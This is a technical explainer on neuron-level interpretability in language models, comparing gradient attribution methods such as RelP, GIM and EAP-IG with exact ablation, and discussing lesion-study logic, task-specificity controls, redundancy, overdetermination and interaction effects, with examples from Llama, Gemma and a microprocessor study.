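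Relevance patching (RelP) replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's MLP layers use the function z × σ(z). RelP treats σ(z) as a constant during the backward pass, so it uses the slope of the line from the origin to the current point instead of the curve's slope at that point.

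The difference is clearest near z = −1.28, where this function reaches its minimum of −0.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of zero. With σ(z) held at 0.218, RelP gives −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, which is exactly what setting z to zero removes from the function's output.

RelP also holds constant the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation layer divides its input. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both carry a signal, which would correct the 360 in the earlier example to 180. RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Its main drawback is that, with the attention weights fixed, it leaves out a neuron's effect on which tokens a head reads from.

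Edin and colleagues' own method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), keeps the gradient through the attention weights. It uses the same halving and fixed normalisation as RelP, and adds a correction for tokens that carry the same information. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.98. Hiding the first token lowers the output only to 0.96, because most of the missing weight goes to the second token. The gradient for the first token's attention score is also small, about 0.01. Hiding both of the first two tokens lowers the output to 0.

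GIM makes the weights more equal during the backward pass by raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become weights. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues chose, the weights in this example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient is larger. The ordinary gradient was accurate for hiding one token, which has only a small effect, but GIM is designed to approximate the effect of hiding several interacting tokens together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this joint effect is not always the right one to measure, and that their method assumes that all the interacting scores change.

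They tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. A higher score means the selected circuits kept more of the model's performance. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out components that make the correct answer less likely can make the circuit do better than the full model. The average covers 11 combinations of model and task, and the other columns show the three for which the benchmark includes exact patching. "Names" is the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary.

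| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Exact patching replaces each connection separately and measures the real effect, yet it did best in only one of the three columns. Accurate scores for single connections don't guarantee a good set of connections, because connections interact. The comparison also depends on the metric, since GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG on a second metric that ignores the signs of the attribution scores.

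### How often do estimates agree with exact interventions?

Testing gradient estimates directly requires running the exhaustive experiment at least once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for three Llama models in *Weight Patching*, intervening on weights instead of activations. They took a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, then copied the weights of one attention head or neuron at a time from the trained version into the base model. They measured how far this moved the base model's internal state in a direction associated with following the instruction. The first-order estimate of this effect multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results.

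They compared the 20 highest-ranked heads and the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons under the two methods and averaged the overlap over six instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas.

| Model | Heads in common | Neurons in common | Exact test of all neurons | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
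| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The estimate is useful because two random lists of 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B would share only about 0.2 percent of their neurons. But it missed nearly half of the 1,000 strongest neurons in that model. The overlap was lower in the two larger models than in the smallest, so it would be risky to assume that the smallest model's 80 percent holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters. The figures also don't transfer directly to ablation, because instruction training may change a neuron's weights only slightly, and a linear estimate is more accurate for a small change than for removing an activation completely.

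The gradient estimate used somewhat more memory than exact patching because it stores activations for the backward pass. For Llama-2-13B, peak memory use was 29 percent higher.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient scores could identify neurons that earlier work had linked to addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses these neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The researchers scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They averaged the scores over 256 prompts of each type and counted how many of the known neurons ranked in the top 40.

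| Type of prompt | Known neurons in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so a random list of 40 would usually contain none of them. The absence of 11 addition neurons from the list doesn't necessarily mean the gradient scores are wrong. The earlier work identified the 28 by finding directions in the layer's output that controlled the answer, then selecting neurons whose outgoing weights aligned with those directions. It didn't select them by ablating each neuron separately, and a neuron can align well but still have a small effect on its own.

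In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues compared how well eight scores worked as the first step of a search. They used each score to select the five highest-ranked neurons per layer on each prompt, then looked for groups that were often selected together. They counted a prompt as explained if one of these groups passed exact tests in at least one layer. Ablating the group had to change the prediction considerably, and ablating almost all the neurons in the tested layers had to do the same. Keeping the group while ablating nearly all the other neurons in those layers had to preserve the prediction.

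| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, lead over the second prediction | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
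| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The three scores without gradients did slightly worse than shuffling the members of groups found with the best score. Like Zeiler and Fergus's examples, this is evidence that strong activation is a poor guide to importance. Multiplying the gradient by the activation clearly improved on the gradient alone, as the first-order formula suggests. However, a score that finds individually important neurons could still do badly in this comparison if those neurons rarely appear together across prompts.

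Different gradient methods can also give very different lists of important components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models. The rank correlation between their scores for attention heads and MLP layers on the same example averaged only 0.36. For single neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.16. Two circuits of equal size with this index would share about 28 percent of their neurons. Some disagreement is expected because the methods estimate slightly different quantities, but a researcher who uses only one should not assume that the other would select the same neurons.

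### Screening first, ablating second

Researchers now usually score every neuron with gradients and then ablate the highest-scoring ones. Ablating a shortlist of 200 neurons one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes 200,000 runs, about 2,300 times fewer than ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can also ablate the whole shortlist together, which takes one run per prompt.

Arora and colleagues used this approach to find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The parents" and used the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the readout. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural openings, then kept the top-ranked ones, set the rest to their mean activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They measured the share of the original behaviour that remained:

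(readout with only the shortlist kept − readout with all neurons ablated) / (readout of the full model − readout with all neurons ablated).

When only about 200 neurons selected by RelP were kept, this share was close to 1 (the same neuron at two token positions counts as two). Ablating those neurons and keeping the rest brought it close to 0, so the selected neurons were nearly sufficient and clearly necessary for this behaviour. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well.

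The choice of unit mattered even more. When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden neurons. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes distinct features more likely to end up in individual neurons. Each output coordinate is a mixture of many neurons.

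These tests confirm that the shortlisted neurons work as a set, but not that each one matters. Arora and colleagues tested smaller groups on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of them with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model output the capital of another state. Changing the activations of the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top answer, even though the same gradient method had selected its neurons.

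Shilov and colleagues applied screening to ten million prompts. Ablating every neuron on those prompts would have taken more than 4 trillion runs. One group they found has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They also ablated every subset of the group and found that several of its neurons could partly replace one another.

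Ablating only the neurons with the highest gradient scores shows which of those scores were too high, but it misses important neurons that the gradient scored too low. These can include neurons that feed into a saturated unit and backup neurons that become active only after another neuron is ablated.

A researcher can partly check the shortlist by ablating a random sample of the neurons left off it. If none of 300 sampled neurons has a sizeable effect, the researcher can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unlisted neurons have one. But 1 percent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,600, many more than the 200 on the shortlist.

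## If removing a neuron does great harm, does that show what it does?

Suppose a language model can add two-digit numbers, but gets every sum wrong once a researcher ablates a particular neuron. The experiment shows that the model needed the neuron to add, on those inputs and with that replacement value, but not that the neuron itself does addition.

A neuron whose removal ruins a model's addition may have no specific role in addition. It may supply something that every task needs, or its removal may give later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, so that they fail for reasons unrelated to addition. The neuron may also suppress another unit. If it normally stops the model from repeating the question, ablating it will make the model repeat the question instead of giving the sum.

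A small example shows why testing a single task can't separate these cases. Suppose that

addition score = g × a and translation score = g × b,

where unit g is 1 and units a and b are both 5. Setting a to zero lowers the addition score from 5 to 0, and so does setting g to zero. On addition alone, the two units look equally important. On translation, ablating a changes nothing, while ablating g again lowers the score to 0. Unit a contributes only to addition, and g is a general requirement.

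### Single weights that wreck a model

Language models contain extreme cases of units like g. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in models with billions of weights. This could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. They call such weights super weights.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu (2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest and have nearly the same values on every input. Setting them to zero severely damages the model's performance, but fixing them at their average values makes almost no difference.

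Like the neuron with a constant activation of about 5 in the earlier example, these activations provide an offset that later layers rely on, so they can't distinguish one sum from another. A researcher who used zero ablation and tested only arithmetic could still rank them as the model's most important arithmetic units.

### Three video games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers and games consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected, so each one could be simulated.

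The "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started each game. If the processor never drew the first picture, they counted that behaviour as lost.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
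| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and any program can use them. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong adds two large numbers before its first picture appears. Removing a transistor that carries a digit in such additions would stop only Donkey Kong. If a fourth game needed the same addition, the transistor would no longer look specific to any one game.

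The way they disabled the transistors also affects the counts. If a transistor would have been on throughout the start of a game, forcing it on changes nothing, even if the game depends on it. Some of the 1,565 transistors with no effect may therefore have been in use. The test also ended at the first picture, so it may have missed transistors that matter only later in a game.

Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable a guide to their function. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show had a function directly related to brightness. A transistor's strong preference did not reveal its role, as with class selectivity in image classifiers.

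They suggest that researchers would learn much more from removing transistors if they could control exactly what the processor was computing. If it performed the same mathematical operation at every step, any transistor whose removal caused errors would at least be one that the operation needed. A game uses many operations at once, so its failure is weak evidence of which one has broken.

### What defenders of lesion studies claim

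Neuroscientists call damage to part of a brain a lesion. Defenders of lesion studies generally argue that recordings of brain activity show only correlations. *Methods matter*, a review of techniques for interfering with brain activity, describes lesions in patients as among the most valuable tools for understanding the brain. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* says they have an "authoritative role in establishing causation", because they indicate which parts of the brain a function needs.

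The chip experiment doesn't contradict this narrower claim, since each of the 186 transistors was necessary for one game to start under the test conditions. Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote in the preprint that one might conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game, but changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, which is closer to the narrower claim.

A defender could also object that a transistor is the wrong size of part to remove. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All those with faulty displays have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the video card. Here the damaged part does have a specific function. Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might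 separate functions roughly. But they consider locating a function only an early step towards understanding it, and Brown's story makes the same point, since the neuropsychologist still doesn't know how a video card produces a picture.

The chip is also much more fragile than most neural networks. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 percent of cases, whereas ablating one unit of a large image classifier usually has little effect on its overall accuracy. We therefore can't learn much about neural networks from the proportions in the table. But the inference has the same problem in a network, which can also reuse one simple operation in many tasks.

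Some biologists have doubted that lesions can show even that a part is necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses Grobstein's argument that damage in one place can stop a distant part from supporting a behaviour that it could otherwise support. Similarly, a later layer of a network can fail when ablation gives it inputs unlike those in training. Grobstein concluded that lesions can show that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. The paper replies that researchers can sometimes infer necessity, for instance when the effect of a lesion neither changes over time nor varies between individuals. A trained network with fixed weights at least avoids the problem of change over time, because it does not relearn after an ablation.

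### Controls

Suppose a researcher ablates several sets of 50 neurons in a language model that scores 90 percent on both addition and grammar. The table gives invented drops in score, in percentage points. The random rows are averages over many draws, and sets A, B and C are similarly active.

| Neurons ablated | Loss on addition | Loss on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 40 | 9 |
| Set B | 10 | 35 |
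| Set C | 45 | 43 |
| 50 random neurons | 1 | 1 |
| 50 random neurons, equally active | 8 | 8 |

Set C looks the most important if we consider only addition. Removing it harms grammar almost as much, so the set probably supports something that both tasks need.

Removing set A does 40 times as much harm to addition as removing ordinary random neurons. But many neurons are nearly inactive on any given input, so removing them changes little. Removing random neurons that are as active as those in set A lowers the addition score by 8 points, and removing A does five times as much harm. The neurons' activity also explains why removing A lowers the grammar score by 9 points, since removing any 50 equally active neurons would lower it by about as much.

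Even with this control, the result for set A could mean only that addition is the more fragile task, so that moderate damage of almost any kind would hurt it first. Set B makes that explanation unlikely because ablating it harms grammar far more than addition. When removing A mainly harms one task and removing B mainly harms another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to a brain region called Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to another region, Wernicke's area, impairs speech comprehension.

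Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two separate modules. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that separate modules can be the best explanation for a double dissociation without being the only possible explanation, and that work on neural networks has added to the alternatives. If removing some of the chip's 186 transistors stops only Donkey Kong and removing others stops only Space Invaders, there is a double dissociation between the two games, although no transistor is dedicated to either game.

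More closely matched tasks can narrow down what set A does. For example, its neurons might recognise digits but not add them. Copying a number requires recognising digits but not adding, so if removing set A greatly harmed copying, that would support this explanation.

The researcher also needs new inputs for the final test, because out of thousands of ablations, some will seem to harm only one task by chance.

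### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two of these controls, random units and other tasks, to language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task described earlier, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used gradient estimates to select the top 10 percent of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half the examples. They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

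The random control gave an encouraging result for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. It ablated the same number of heads and layers, drawn at random from outside the circuit. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating the random set did, by an average of 56 percent of the model's original accuracy. For circuits found with RelP, the average difference was 11 percent.

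The comparison with other tasks was much less favourable. The researchers defined a specificity gap:

loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss on it from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for science questions would typically harm addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit, mainly because the circuits share many components. Their average Jaccard index was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their components. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers.

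A gap near zero could also arise if both ablations damaged the model so badly that it had no accuracy left. To look for task-specific parts, the researchers separated the components that two circuits shared from those found in only one. Ablating the unshared components generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, whose unshared components accounted for 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

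Neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks but varied between examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically contained 3.9 percent of the neurons selected for a given example, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and layers. Ablating the neuron circuit for the names task did not change accuracy on that task. So a neuron circuit can be specific to a task and still leave out most of the neurons that appear important on a particular input.

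The larger components still had low specificity with mean ablation, where their gaps were only 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. The choice of zero as the replacement therefore does not explain their low specificity.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for double dissociations on a larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

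Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. They then ablated these neurons while the model performed each of the other 45 tasks, which gave 2,070 combinations. To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the other prompt in the pair.

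Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on average when the two tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 percent when they were from different ones.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

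This is strong evidence of specificity because it holds in both directions. The fragility of language tasks could not explain the table, since ablating the formal reasoning neurons harms formal reasoning much more than it harms other domains. The models' written answers showed the same division, with grammatical mistakes but mostly correct reasoning when the language neurons were removed, and fluent writing but wrong conclusions when the physical reasoning neurons were removed.

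Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the paired prompt changes nothing if the two values are the same, so this method could miss general-purpose neurons that are equally active on both prompts. Zero ablation would detect those neurons, and Han and colleagues report similar results with it, so missing them probably doesn't explain the separation between domains.

Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, since social reasoning tasks mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Other tests that controlled for similarity in meaning between prompts also indicated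 that vocabulary was not the whole explanation.

These results concern sets of neurons, not individual ones. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1 percent of the neurons would be about 459, and the models in this experiment were larger. A large drop in performance across arithmetic, logic and code also does not identify the operation that the neurons perform.

### One neuron and repetition loops

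Researchers sometimes make stronger claims about a single neuron when changing it stops an unwanted behaviour. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) studies a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models, which can get stuck repeating themselves when they write long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the small E2B model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

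Researchers searched for neurons whose activations made the repeated word more likely. The E2B model looped 13 times on the 128 outputs they used for the search. Zeroing the three strongest candidates in one layer reduced this to 4. Multiplying the output of one of these neurons by −1 reduced the count to zero.

Reversing a neuron's output changes its contribution twice as much as removing it does. If the neuron adds 2 to the logit of the repeated word, zeroing it lowers that logit by 2 and reversing it lowers the logit by 4. The larger drop can stop a loop that other neurons would have kept going, so the success of the reversal overstates how much the model had relied on this neuron.

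The result also mostly disappeared on new outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues tested each edit on 96 outputs not used in the search, with new random seeds and new or reworded prompts. The single-neuron edit stopped five loops but started three others. They also compared their main edits with five random ones, which made the same kind of change to the same number of units in the same layers.

| Model and edit | Loops before | Loops after | Comparison with random edits |
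|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, 1 neuron reversed | 6 | 4 | – |
| E2B, 1 reversed and 1 amplified | 6 | 1 | Better than all five only without thinking |
| E4B, 3 neurons zeroed | 18 | 2 | Better than all five in both modes |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 | 3 | Better than all five only with thinking |
| 26B, 3 experts switched off | 9 | 6 | No better |

(An expert is a block of neurons that the 26B model uses only for some tokens.)

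The evidence is strongest for the three neurons in E4B, since editing them worked on new outputs and worked better than every random edit. But the random neurons were not chosen to match the selected ones in activity. If the selected neurons were unusually active, some of the edit's advantage could come from disturbing the network more, and not from any special role those neurons have in loops.

The searches didn't identify a stable set of loop neurons either. When the researchers repeated the ranking on different loops from the same prompt, E4B's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.056, and the lists of the top 100 neurons shared about 10 percent of their entries. They therefore use the rankings to pick candidate neurons to test, and do not claim to have found a circuit that causes loops.

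In E2B, zeroing the output of layers 13 to 15 changed the probability of the next repeated word the most, but the edits that prevented loops acted in layers 10 and 12. The later layers may produce the repeated word once a loop has started, while the earlier ones affect whether the loop starts.

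## If removing a neuron changes nothing, is it unimportant?

Some neurons have no effect under ablation because they are idle. A ReLU neuron whose activation is already zero, for example, stays the same under zero ablation. But a neuron that contributes to the network's calculation can also show no effect, for at least four reasons:

- The readout is saturated, so it hardly moves whatever happens inside the network.
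- The neuron has several effects that cancel.
- Other neurons can support the output without it.
- The effect is real but too small to measure.

### Saturated readouts

In the two-class example from the first section, ablating a unit lowered the correct class's logit by 2. On the input the classifier was nearly certain about, this raised the loss by only 0.016. A researcher who measured the loss on inputs like that could conclude that most of the network's units are unimportant.

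Models that write out their reasoning before answering are an extreme case. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on school maths problems. The models' reasoning usually states the answer, so they only have to copy it at the end. Their average loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, or probabilities of about 99.99 and 99.6 percent. Removing the reasoning from the context raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

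Mishra scored each attention head by how much mean ablation raised the loss on either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens. On the answer tokens, a single head accounted for at least 96 percent of total importance in two of the models, so hundreds of other heads seemed almost irrelevant. Mishra then pruned the heads with the lowest scores. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning by the answer-token scores left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning the same number of heads by the reasoning-token scores. So many heads with almost no measured effect on the answer tokens were necessary for solving the problems. The results for the two larger models varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

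Saturation probably doesn't fully explain the bad pruning decisions. Mishra also scored heads on the answer tokens with the reasoning removed. The loss was then far from zero, but pruning by these scores did about as badly. The answer tokens may be a poor readout simply because ablating a head cannot damage reasoning that is already in the context. The experiment therefore cannot detect a head that the model needs only for producing the reasoning.

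### Effects that cancel

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder makes him duck, and ducking saves him. But his survival does not depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had never moved. The danger the boulder creates is cancelled by the ducking it causes.

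A neuron's effects can cancel in the same way, as in the earlier example of a neuron that raises a logit directly but also activates a later neuron that lowers it. If the two effects are equal in size, ablating the first neuron leaves the logit unchanged. A researcher can still measure its direct contribution by ablating it while holding the later neuron at its original activation. Effects can also cancel when they are averaged across inputs, which a researcher can avoid by averaging their absolute sizes.

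A unit with little effect on the final output may also have a large effect on an important intermediate step. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the features it uses to continue a numbered list. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts these features from the model's activations, and each is meant to have a recognisable meaning. The researchers found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it, because their search did not consider features that mattered only to other features.

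Mueller repeated the search with the activation of that layer-3 feature as the readout and found features that detect particular numbers, sequences of numbers, and increasing sequences. The original search had missed these features, even though they help explain how the model recognises that a list is counting upwards.

Following every local influence can produce a list of units too long to interpret. Mueller's search also found features for a particular citation format, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues sequences.

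### Interactions

When two units are involved, the joint effect of ablating both can differ from the sum of their single-unit effects. The difference is their interaction:

interaction = joint effect − (effect of a alone + effect of b alone).

The table shows three simple functions in which a and b are both 1 and ablation sets them to 0.

| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
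|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second row is the capped sum from the earlier section on gradients. Each unit appears to have no effect when removed alone, but removing both eliminates the whole output. In the third row, the output needs both units, so removing either one eliminates it. The single-unit effects then add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to explain.

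Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the capped sum to show that occlusion and gradients can both miss important inputs. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares every activation with its value on a reference input and divides the total change in output among the inputs. With a reference of zero, it gives a and b 0.5 each. For some other functions, such as min(a, b), the basic version of DeepLIFT gives all the credit to one input when the two are unequal, although both are relevant. To handle this case, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

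### Overdetermination

Philosophers call the capped sum's problem overdetermination. In an influential theory of causation, which goes back to David Hume and which David Lewis formalised in 1973, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have been enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so under this theory neither rock caused it to break.

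An occlusion map can fail in the same way on a photograph of two dogs, giving both dogs scores near zero, as with the dog's two eyes in the earlier example.

Mueller argues that searches based on single ablations systematically miss redundant causes. If networks represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these searches will miss those kinds more often, so treating the omissions as a small random loss is risky.

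One could object that overdetermination assumes a cause either works or does not, while the effects of neurons come in degrees, so two redundant neurons might each still have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the units whose effects exceed some threshold, which makes the distinction binary again.

Mueller also acknowledges that redundancy of the two-rocks kind may be less common in networks than this argument suggests. When several units support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a detectable effect. As of 2024, according to Mueller, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known examples involved a different process, in which units take over only after another unit is lost.

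More varied inputs can help reveal redundant units. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make a country's name more likely. If every question in a dataset contains both kinds of term, either neuron alone may be enough. On questions with only geographical terms, ablating the first neuron will lower the score.

### Removing a unit and restoring it

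A researcher can also detect redundancy by ablating both units and then restoring one. In the capped sum, restoring either a or b raises the output from 0 to 1, so both appear important. In the product, restoring only one leaves the output at 0.

The difference between removing and restoring a unit is exactly the interaction. Let f(a, b) be the output. Removing a from the full network changes the output by f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), while restoring it on its own changes the output by f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). Subtracting the first from the second gives

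f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(1, 1) − f(0, 0),

which is the joint effect minus the two single effects. Therefore

effect of restoring a = effect of removing a + interaction.

For the capped sum this gives 0 + 1 = 1, and for the product it gives 1 − 1 = 0.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the connections between a model's components. It describes combinations like the three in the table as ADDER, OR and AND gates. Removing connections one at a time identifies those in AND and ADDER gates, while restoring them identifies those in OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit by each method and compare the two. Connections found only by restoration belong to OR gates, those found only by removal belong to AND gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

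Their analysis also helps explain why repeated searches of the same model can find different circuits. Many searches remove connections one at a time and discard each one whose removal barely affects the output. When the search reaches an OR gate with two connections, it discards whichever it tests first, then has to keep the other because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour with only one of the two connections. But if a researcher ablates that circuit in the full model, the discarded connection can still support the output.

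In experiments on language models, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths that have different functions and are all necessary.

Comparing the two circuits works well only if both searches are equally strict. If the removal search keeps fewer connections than the restoration search, some ordinary additive connections will appear only in the restoration circuit and look redundant. Chen and colleagues introduced a score to measure this mismatch.

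Even with matched standards, testing units one at a time can miss some kinds of redundancy. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are active, and 0 otherwise. Removing one unit from the full set leaves the output at 1, and restoring one unit to an empty set leaves it at 0. Every unit has zero effect in both tests, so a researcher would have to remove or restore pairs to see that they matter.

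### Six neurons after "an"

Shilov and colleagues ablated every subset of the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". In all 64 tests, they also ablated every other MLP neuron in the same six layers, except four that are important on a large share of all prompts. They used 100 prompts on which the six neurons, as a group, had already passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency.

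The table shows the average KL divergence from the original prediction. For comparison, the last column gives the KL divergence in an invented two-class model. In this model, six neurons each add 2 to the logit of the right class, which is 6 higher than the logit of the wrong class.

| Neurons removed | "An" group | Invented additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 | 0.01 |
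| Two (for the "an" group, a particular pair) | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Three (that pair and a particular third neuron) | 2.20 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 | 5.97 |

The strongest neuron in the "an" group is in layer 14. Removing only this neuron raised the KL divergence by no more than about 0.01. With all six neurons removed, the divergence was 4.56, and restoring only this one reduced it to 0.68. By the formula above, nearly all of that 3.88 reduction comes from the neuron's interaction with the other five.

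Replacing the strongest neuron did not require all five of the others. Keeping only the neurons from layers 5 and 12 gave a KL divergence of about 0.2, lower than keeping only the strongest neuron. All five are in earlier layers than the strongest neuron, so their activations cannot have changed in response to its removal, although activations in layers after the 14th could have.

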